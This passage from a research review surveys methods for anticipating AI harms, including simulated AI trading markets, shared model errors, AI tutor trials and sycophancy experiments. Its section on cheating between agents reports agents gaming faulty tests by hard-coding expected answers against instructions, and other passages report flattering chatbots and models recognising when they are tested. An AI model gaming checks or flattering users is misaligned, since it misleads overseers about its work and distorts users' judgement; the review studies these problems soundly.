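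All three groups wrote about job losses, inaccurate or sensational news, disinformation and a more divided public. News consumers wrote much more than the others about personal harm such as addiction and mental illness, while hacking came up mainly among the technology workers. A company that had asked only its own engineers would probably have heard little about mental health, yet by 2025 people were discussing "AI psychosis". The groups were small and mostly white and well educated, so the stories show which harms people can think of but can't be used to estimate how common each worry is.

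*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) looks for mechanisms of harm instead of telling stories, which suit harms to particular people. Schön and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed six experts, two each on agriculture, oil and gas, and waste management. They describe, for example, the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes a product cheaper and people use more of it. If a developer halves the energy needed for each answer and people then request three times as many answers, total energy use rises by half, even though the developer's efficiency figures improve. Schön and colleagues treat their interviews as illustrations, not evidence, and do not try to measure the harm precisely. But an investigator who knows the mechanism can tell which figure to collect, in this case total energy use rather than energy per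 answer.

### What the public notices and overlooks

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 American adults, nearly all in August 2025. Each participant read about one of 24 situations involving a fictional chatbot, such as a request for a nut-free recipe. About half suggested what might go wrong. The rest read what went wrong (for example, the recipe contained nuts) and judged how likely this was in real life. Everyone then described a possible consequence.

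Of the answers suggesting failures, 27.8% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% mentioned invented facts. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use, the improper collection of training data, or developers who fail to explain what a model cannot do. Li and colleagues conclude that people notice the failures they can see in a chatbot's answers. If so, people will often miss systemic risks, because a user who spots a false answer cannot see whether many others received the same one.

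Participants did think of wider harms when they explained their general opinion of AI's impact, before they read any situation. Job losses came up in 12.8% of answers, environmental damage in 11.6%, and a loss of creativity or critical thinking in 10.4%. The situations alone might never have revealed the environmental worry, because Li and colleagues had left out AI's demand for resources, reasoning that it tends not to show in single interactions. The sample was also unusual, since about 85% of participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey.

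### Lists that language models help to write

Using experts and survey participants is slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models for parts of the work. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) gives a prompt for a 300-word story, set in 2029, about a harm from the use of generative AI in news media. The researchers specify the type of harm in the prompt, so the model elaborates on a risk they already know about.

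Models can also replace the people who judge such stories. For *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), six or seven lay people rated the severity, magnitude and plausibility of each of 234 scenarios covering 39 types of impact. The researchers then refined their instructions to a language model until it gave similar ratings, so that it could assess far more scenarios than people could. A model that matches the lay raters will probably also underrate whatever they underrated.

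An organisation that instead asks several models to draft its list of risks may find that they miss the same ones. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for 1,321 AI researchers who had been asked the same question. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones.

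Kauk thinks the models probably echo their training data, including published surveys of experts. If so, their errors are highly correlated, and 241 answers may contain little more information than a few independent ones. He asked about only one risk, and models might differ more when they write a whole list. An organisation could test this easily by asking ten models for a list of risks and counting how many items appear on only one list.

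### How a list from 2021 has fared

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues searched scientific papers, news articles and reports by civil society groups, and listed 21 risks of language models. Kieslich and colleagues summarise the list in six categories, which the table compares with later events.

| Category in 2021 | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Saeri and colleagues count discriminatory outputs among the harms that people already suffer daily | Observed |
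| Information hazards, such as data leaks | Li and colleagues based one situation on a reported disclosure of a person's contact details | Observed |
| Misinformation | They based another on a legal letter that cited nonexistent precedents | Observed |
| Malicious use | Bengio and colleagues report that fraudsters used fake voices and videos to obtain millions from companies | Observed |
| Harm from interaction, such as manipulation | Researchers found some Claude conversations that might seriously distort users' beliefs | Observed, but the extent is unclear |
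| Automation, access and environmental harm | Schön and colleagues link a 29% rise in Microsoft's emissions largely to AI infrastructure, while the effect on jobs is disputed | Partly observed |

The list did well, but broad categories are hard to get wrong. Almost any crime committed with a chatbot would confirm "malicious use". One documented case is enough to prove that a leak, a false citation or a fraud has occurred. An effect on employment is harder to confirm, because someone has to add up many small changes and show that AI caused them. The predictions still in dispute are therefore mostly about diffuse harm, and they would be even if Weidinger and colleagues had foreseen every type of harm equally well.

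More specific predictions have been less accurate so far. Kieslich and colleagues' participants often set their stories about disinformation in an election or a war, but Narayanan and Kapoor judged in 2025 that the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. Some participants also predicted mass unemployment, for which there is still no clear evidence. The five-year period they were considering ends in 2028, so they may still be right.

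The six categories also leave out some harms that have since appeared, such as sexual imagery made without consent. In a ten-country survey cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% of respondents said that someone had made such images of them. Weidinger and colleagues could hardly have listed this, since they were writing about language models, not image generators. The categories also omit the risk that models recognise when someone is testing them. Models have become more likely to do this, and Bengio and colleagues say it could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. None of the categories describes harm that arises because many people receive similar outputs, as with the repeated passwords.

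This check covers one well-known list, which people may remember partly because it proved accurate. A fairer test would separately score each item on every list published in 2021, including the forgotten lists.

### Long lists and experts who agree

The 24 risks in the Delphi study came from a collection by Slattery and colleagues, who had found 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks. Checking all 1,725 for an hour each would take one employee about a year. Lists grow this long because adding an item takes almost no effort, while anyone who leaves out a harm that later occurs may look negligent. Compilers also often list risks without judging how plausible they are, as in the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues.

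Ranking the risks requires a common scale for very different harms. Saeri and colleagues used a scale that treats a million deaths as equal in severity to permanent authoritarian rule, although they admit that the second might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. Their five most severe risks were practically tied, with scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. When the experts each chose their three greatest concerns, no risk appeared in more than 26.8% of the choices.

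Where experts do agree, they may all be relying on the same information. In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warned the United Nations' member states that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. This is essentially the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues had described in a February report. Yoshua Bengio chaired that report and also signed a message that accompanied the UN panel's. At least six people who wrote the February report also co-wrote the Delphi study, and many of the Delphi study's writers served on its panel. The warning may well be right, but these three sources are not independent of one another.

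The Delphi method can add to this problem. Experts who see the other answers may move towards the middle because a good argument persuaded them or because most people are there, and the final figures look the same either way. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe after three rounds, which suggests that they did not just follow the majority. Researchers could learn more by keeping each expert's first answer, given before seeing the others, and later scoring both the first and final answers against events.

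## Simulations and tests of many models together

Researchers can check some warnings before harm occurs by building a small version of the situation. They put many AI models into an artificial market or team, or give hundreds of models the same questions, and look for effects that a test of one model would miss. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns organisations that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

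### A market of AI traders

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between an asset's price and its fair value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its five orders.

Any two sensible traders buy when the price is far below fair value, so agreement alone proves little. Ross and colleagues therefore split each order into two parts:

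a = λG + r

Here a is the size of the order (negative for a sale), G is fair value minus price, and λ is the model's usual reaction to each dollar of that gap, which the researchers estimated by fitting a straight line. The remainder r is the part of the order that the gap does not explain. If a model usually buys 1.5 shares per dollar of gap but buys 36 shares rather than 30 when the gap is $20, r is 6. Two models' remainders are correlated if their orders tend to depart from their own fitted lines in the same direction in the same scenarios.

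Across the 21 pairs of the seven models, the correlation was higher in pairs of more capable models, whether the researchers measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or by users' votes in the Chatbot Arena. With the MMLU-Pro scores, capability and shared provider together explained 58% of the variation between pairs, but only capability was statistically significant. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and by the formula for correlated errors, averaging any number of models could not bring this below 0.010. Averaging eight models would give about 0.011, compared with 0.003 if their remainders were independent.

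The link with capability is only suggestive. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and an ordinary significance test overstates the evidence. Most of the models were small and cheap. The fitted line accounts only for the gap, so r also includes reasonable responses to the trend or to analysts' views. Better models may therefore agree more just because they respond to the same information more consistently.

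The lack of a provider effect is even weaker evidence. Ross and colleagues list two models from each of four companies, and any seven of those eight models include only three pairs from the same company, which is too few to show that the provider makes no difference.

They then simulated a market with one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Copies of one AI model traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random, and the price moved with the balance of orders. As the share of AI traders rose, the price stayed closer to the true value. In markets with only AI traders, the average error was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini was the least capable of the three models, but it placed the largest orders for a given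 gap between the price and the true value. Acting alike helped here because the traders shared accurate information.

In another version, every trader received eight pieces of commentary each round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high and that traders should use a lower figure. With the price at 100 and fair value at 120, an agent that followed this advice would value the asset at 96 or less and sell instead of buying. Adding AI traders now made pricing worse. With only AI traders, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. With neutral commentary, every order from all three models had moved the price toward fair value, so a bank that tested its agent only on ordinary news would have found nothing wrong.

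The simulation leaves out much of what real markets contain, such as related assets and buyers who withdraw in a crisis. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only five times, or three times in the experiments with commentary. They also gave the misinformation to every trader in every round, so the result shows what happens once all the traders are misled, but not how easily they could all be misled. They did not give human traders the same commentary for comparison, and each market contained a single AI model, so the experiment could not test whether a mix of models would do better.

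AI traders can fail in this way without copying each other. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes experiments at the Federal Reserve in which language models followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. It also cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings that researchers had put in their prompts. Both findings fit the simulated market, where the danger came from a common source of text.

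### Mistakes that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' errors. It uses results from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's with 349 models and Helm with 71, each of which tested its models on the same multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question on Helm wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers.

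Random picking is a weak baseline, because question writers usually make some wrong options more tempting than others. People taking the same tests would also share mistakes, but Kim and colleagues did not measure how many. Tempting options cannot easily explain, however, why one pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no published link between the two.

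The same paper simulates hiring with 60 real résumés and 20 language models. Each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms chose at random and independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). With 20 firms using a variety of language models, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none. Some of the roughly 12 applicants in the excluded 20% may have been a poor fit.

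Kim and colleagues also ran a version in which each firm had one job to fill, and a shared model had some advantages. Applicants who received offers had more to choose from, so they got employers they liked better. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when all firms used the same model, but raised it about sevenfold when firms ranked people at random. A shared model therefore gave less advantage to people with time to send many applications. Firms did worst with a single shared model and best when they all used recent, accurate models, even though the errors of these models were more correlated than those of randomly selected models.

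Shared errors also weaken a common safety check, in which developers have one model grade another's answers. A grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. In Kim and colleagues' tests, graders systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own developer.

### Answers that sound alike

An open-ended request, such as one for a slogan, has no right answer, so researchers compare whole texts. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 70 models to 100 requests based on real chatbot use, with each model answering each request 50 times. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, then scored the similarity of pairs, with 1 for identical lists and about 0 for unrelated ones. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request averaged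 above 0.8. Averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe an iPhone case, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Interpreting such scores requires knowing how similar two different answers to the same request would be anyway. Jiang and colleagues provided only pairs of answers to unrelated requests for comparison, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, and they acknowledge in their revised paper that this is not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used the original team's data for a stricter comparison, between answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Ordinary pairs scored above 0.8 two to three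 times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

Neither team has a usable human baseline. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test of 15 models, about 80% of the metaphors for time mentioned a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers to three requests but gave up because they suspected most submissions came from chatbots. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who compared models and people on creative tasks and found that the models' answers resembled each other much more than the people's did.

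Users can get more varied answers by asking for them. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or the obvious metaphor, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. However, the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and such instructions help only if users or developers add them.

### Model collapse and knowledge collapse

Similar output could also reduce variety over time, because developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. Researchers first studied this with one model at a time. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that repeatedly training models on generated data leads to model collapse, in which quality declines with each generation. Rare content tends to disappear early, because a model seldom produces it and its successor then has few examples to learn from. The early predictions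 of collapse assumed that developers would throw the human data away. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) recounts that later research proposed keeping some of the human data and adding the generated text to it.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, studied what happens when several models learn from each other. Knowledge collapse means that the ideas in circulation shrink to a narrow and possibly inaccurate set. Hodel and West divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its share. The copies then generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among the copies again as training data. They did this for ten rounds and each time measured how well the models predicted real text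 held back from training.

The single model did best at first because it had all the data, but it kept the best average for only two or three rounds, depending on the type of model. An experiment stopped after two rounds would therefore have favoured it. Over ten rounds, groups of four did best, while groups of 16 started badly but improved. With a larger model, the single copy deteriorated faster and groups of 16 did best. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text in each round narrowed the differences but did not remove them.

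These models had 125 million to 350 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while Hodel and West think leading models probably have trillions. Each copy in a large group also trained on less text, which could have affected the result, although their follow-up checks suggest that this does not fully explain it. Skill at predicting Wikipedia text is also an indirect measure of the range of ideas. The experiment supports keeping models different, but it cannot show whether knowledge is collapsing now.

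### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in a team can influence each other much faster than through training data, because they read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check by exploiting its flaws, spreads this way. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent reward hacked if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by writing the expected answer into its code.

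| What the agent could read | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from others (working alone) | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with a cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| Code from six neighbours in a network of 256, none of whom had cheated | 2% |
| The same, with at least one neighbour who had cheated | 44% |

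A developer that tested the agent alone would have seen the 7%. Teams could also start cheating without an example to copy. When the instructions added that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 33% of team members cheated in the first round, before they could see any other work. The added sentence had a similar effect on agents working alone, where 30 of 68 (44%) cheated, so careless wording explains part of the problem.

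Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two. But once the system had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. Among agents that had read an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%.

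Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and about 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. In the networks, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on another problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold elsewhere, because Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model.

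### Does a mix of providers help?

Studies disagree about how much buying models from several companies protects against shared failures. Ross and colleagues conclude that it does not address the main cause, though they had only three same-company pairs. Kim and colleagues had many more, and their results differ between datasets. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models from one company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy and other features. Two models that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 5 points more often. On Helm, the increases were 2.2 points for a shared company and about 13.5 for high accuracy. In the résumé ratings, Kim and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of a shared company from zero.

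A more direct approach is to measure how different the models are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did this with file compression. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, the distance between texts x and y is:

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

If two answers each compress to 100 bytes, and to 130 bytes when joined, the distance between them is 0.3. If the joined text compresses to 190 bytes, the answers share little structure and the distance is 0.9. Tieman and Markou then scrambled the order of the bytes in each text and repeated the calculation, so that they could subtract the part of the distance that comes only from length and choice of characters.

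They applied this to 38 models' answers to open-ended requests and checked how often the same models gave identical wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Pairs that differed more shared fewer wrong answers. The correlation was modest, at −0.216 after allowing for capability and similarity of meaning, and accounted for about 5% of the remaining variation. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou suspect that the gain is small partly because today's models differ so little.

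Mixing different models can also cause problems. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) simulated an asset market with 15 language models and found that mixed groups sometimes produced price bubbles even though only a minority of the agents tended to form them. More advanced models adapted to the others and could profit from weaker ones, which sometimes made prices more volatile. Vaid did not test teams with models from different companies, but did plant honest agents in the large networks, where they made up a quarter of the total. Cheating still reached 30% when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings. Adding one well-behaved model to a team may therefore achieve little unless it can issue warnings.

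Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what the models would share. A second provider helps against faults specific to the first provider's model, but it does not help if every model reads the same false report, and it helps little with errors that come from training data all the companies use. Hodel and West's groups benefited from diversity because the copies had learned from different text, which buying from different providers does not guarantee. A buyer would learn more by running the candidate models on its own cases and counting the errors they share than by counting suppliers.

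### From a mechanism to its size

A simulation can show that a mechanism exists. If agents pass their individual tests but fail together in even one simulated market, then testing each agent separately is not sufficient. Researchers can run simulations before any firm deploys the agents, so this is one of the few methods that can provide evidence of a risk before anyone is harmed.

A simulation or test of this kind cannot show how large the harm would be in practice. In Ross and colleagues' market, the damage grew with the share of AI traders. Applying the result to a real exchange would require knowing that share, how many firms use similar models, how often the same false report reaches them all, and how soon people would intervene. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that measured herding among AI agents in live trading or recorded coordination between firms in a live market.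 The "five to seven times" figure therefore describes only one artificial market. The 94% figure applies only after a cheat has appeared and the system has accepted it. Nobody knows how often that happens, so 94% should not be read as the rate at which agents cheat at work.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm, and comparing simulations with observational data. Their guidance assumes that one organisation controls all the agents, which is not true of a stock exchange or a labour market. Some studies across many models would require no new tests, because leaderboards already put the same questions to hundreds of models. Kim and colleagues urge the people who run leaderboards to track shared errors continuously.

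## Randomised experiments with people

Simulations of AI agents leave out the people who use AI. Experiments can measure how people respond to AI, at least in the conditions the researchers set up. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign some participants to get an AI system and compare them with those who do not get it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, skill, motivation and every other trait, including those nobody recorded. If the groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, the system caused the difference.

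A study without random assignment leaves more room for doubt. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona whose schools introduced an AI maths tutor called Goblins. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in the year-end test than similar pupils who used it less. A gain of that size would lift a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. But keener pupils may have practised more and might have done just as well without the tutor.

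### Better stories, less variety

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence adventure story. The writers were randomly assigned to work alone, to have the option of requesting one story idea from the language model GPT-4, or to have the option of requesting up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help. Access to up to five ideas raised ratings for novelty by 8.1% and ratings for usefulness (whether a story suited its readers and could become a publishable book) by 9.0%. The least creative writers gained most, and the most creative gained almost nothing.

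Doshi and Hauser also measured how similar each story's meaning was to the average of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, stories were 0.87 points more similar when writers had access to one AI idea and 0.72 points more similar when they had access to five. The scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases are about a tenth of the normal range. A writer who looked only at their own story could not have noticed the change. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer has a reason to use AI but the stories become less varied if everyone does.

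Part of the loss of variety may come from the experiment's set-up. All writers with the same topic got ideas from the same one-line request to the same model, and they could not reword the request. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the experiment with plots from ten different AI personas. It concludes that the loss may result from giving everyone the same tool in the same form, and that designers can build variety into the tool.

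How people and AI divide the work also matters. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), participants wrote a story without AI on the first day and with AI on the second. Their unaided stories had an average genre similarity of 0.53. This rose to about 0.59 when AI did most of the creative work, but did not rise significantly when people still helped to find and outline the ideas. The study randomised only the working arrangements on the second day, so the comparison with unaided writing could partly reflect practice or boredom. Genre is also a coarse measure, since two detective stories can have entirely different plots.

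*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) compared networks of people, of AI models and of both as they produced stories over many rounds, and found that the mixed network ended with the most varied stories. It had started at about the same level of variety as the human network. The AI-only network had the most varied stories in the first five rounds, but its variety then declined steadily. In the mixed network, AI models contributed stories alongside people, which differs from a world where every writer consults an AI assistant.

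According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) found the same clustering outside fiction, when people brainstormed with ChatGPT. But *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) argues that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and users. The evidence supports a warning about many people using one model in the same way, although it does not show how much variety a country's books or advertisements have lost.

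### Flattery that users like

Users can also prefer a system that worsens their judgement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 language models approved of users' reported actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

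In the main experiment, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot over eight turns. They were randomly assigned a chatbot that either endorsed or condemned their behaviour. Those with the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those with the critical version, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined conflicts and 1,605 other participants. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had been criticised.

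Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and were about 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. Many described it as objective or fair. A developer that chose between the two versions by user ratings would therefore have picked the one that made people less willing to admit fault. Users are poor judges of this harm because they never see what they would have thought after different advice. A friend who does not get an apology is also harmed, but does not rate the chatbot. Ratings are therefore a weak way to detect the problem, although public complaints can work, as when OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025.

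The 25% is the gap between an adviser that always approves and one that always condemns, so it does not show how either compares with no advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Cheng and colleagues had considered neutral replies, but readers often took these as approval.

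*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group without a chatbot. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it and forecasting share prices. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. An ordinary chatbot then gave its users 63% more arguments for their own side than against it. Even so, users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. Of 249 experts asked beforehand, 82% had predicted the opposite.

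When the chatbot was instructed to flatter users more, this effect was weaker, but people did not end up further apart than those who had no chatbot. Participants also found this version less useful and less enjoyable, which conflicts with the idea that users always want more flattery. Similarly, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that the answers users prefer are only somewhat more validating on average, and that the preference for validation is often strongest where agreement is appropriate.

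Flattery may do more damage in a quarrel, where the user wants to be right, than in a decision about shares. Flattering chatbots do not always make people more extreme, but a developer still cannot tell from a good rating whether its chatbot gave good advice or pleasant advice. Conlon and Schwardmann's reassuring result also involves a group effect, because a chatbot that draws opposite sides together makes people's choices more alike. That helps if the chatbot is right, as it often was on questions with a correct answer, but it would spread a mistake just as well.

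Most of these experiments involved a single session. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies, one of them three weeks long, with 3,075 people. It finds that flattering AI changed how participants approached their close relationships. Even three weeks is short compared with the years over which people may confide in a chatbot.

### Three trials of AI tutors

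In 2026, three research teams reported randomised trials of AI tutors with quite different results. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms used Gemini in about half their maths lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned these lessons, and pupils worked in pairs. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to lift a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Stronger pupils gained more, and the estimates imply a gain of only about 0.06 standard deviations for a pupil who started one standard deviation below average.

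The gains were much smaller in Tennessee, where Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools over two years. They randomly chose which grades would use the practice website Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in remedial maths sessions. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year, about as much as other research would predict for the website alone. The median pupil sent the tutor no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised. Because pupils received the website and the tutor together, the trial cannot show what the tutor contributed.

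In a trial at the University of Maryland with 30 instructors and 2,379 students, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose half of the instructors to add an AI assistant to their course websites (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Among classes that taught the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant, and participation in online course activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but this difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

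Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the assistant caused the fall of 0.29 standard deviations in grades, because only about 15% of the students who had access ever used it. If the whole fall came from those students, their grades would have had to drop by nearly two standard deviations, even though about 40% of them used the assistant only once. Instructors with the assistant may have taught differently, or chance may have put stricter markers in that group, which can easily happen with 30 instructors. The objection is strong, and the trial is poor evidence that using an AI tutor harms learning.

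The three trials differed in what the tool did, how often students used it and what it replaced, so an average of their results would describe none of the sites. The tool's design seems to matter a good deal. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams taken without it. Pupils whose version gave only guidance did not do worse. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors built AI tools for their own courses, and their students did better in supervised exams. Course evaluations did not change, so ratings can miss a benefit as well as a harm.

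According to Barshay, Maryland's provost had asked for the trial before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. This was a sensible precaution, since she could not have predicted what would happen at her own university from the success in Sierra Leone.

### When one person's gain is another's loss

An ordinary trial assumes that giving AI to one person does not change anyone else's outcome. Statisticians call this the assumption of no interference. Spillovers violate it, and adding participants does not fix the problem.

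Suppose that 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and that an AI writing tool makes its users 1.5 times as likely to get a job as non-users. Researchers give the tool to a random half of the applicants. Of the 500 users, 60 (12%) get a job, compared with 40 (8%) of the 500 non-users, so the trial correctly shows that users do better. The government then gives everyone the tool. There are still only 100 jobs, so 10% of applicants get one, the same share as before the tool existed.

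| Share of applicants using AI | Users who get a job | Non-users who get a job | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 13.3% | 8.9% | 10% |
| 50% | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| 75% | 10.9% | 7.3% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | – | 10% |

Let Y(1, s) be the success rate of users when a share s of applicants use the tool, and Y(0, s) the success rate of non-users. The effect of moving from no use to universal use is:

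Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)] + [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, s)] + [Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0)]

The trial measures only the first bracket, which is 4 percentage points when half of the applicants use the tool. The second bracket is what users lose when everyone else adopts it (10% − 12%, or −2 points). The third is the loss that users had already caused non-users (8% − 10%, another −2 points), so the three brackets add up to zero. The spillover here makes the tool look beneficial, whereas in the earlier job-board example it hid a loss by hurting both groups equally.

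The same problem may affect some of the real experiments. Doshi and Hauser's raters read a random mix of stories by writers with and without AI. A story that seems original in that mix might seem less so if every other writer had used AI too. Oreopoulos and Low report part of their result as a rise of 1.3 places in national percentile rank per term. If every pupil in the country took part and improved equally, they would all know more maths, but nobody's rank would rise once the test's publisher updated its norms.

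### Assigning whole groups and different rates of use

Researchers can capture spillovers by assigning whole groups. If each town in the example were a separate job market, they could give the tool to everyone in some towns and to nobody in others. Both kinds of town would have a success rate of 10%, and the trial would correctly find no benefit. The tutor trials in Sierra Leone and Tennessee assigned whole classrooms and grades, so their results include any effect that classmates had on each other. *Helping the Many by Tutoring the Few* (Bingley, Dietrichson and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers almost always evaluate tutoring by assigning individual pupils within schools, which hides any effect on classmates.

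A more informative design randomises in two stages. Researchers first randomly choose what share of people in each town will get the tool, for instance 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and then randomly choose which people get it. The table above shows what such an experiment would find. The success rate of non-users falls from 10% in towns without the tool to 7.3% in towns where three-quarters of applicants have it. Non-users never had the tool, so this fall must be a spillover.

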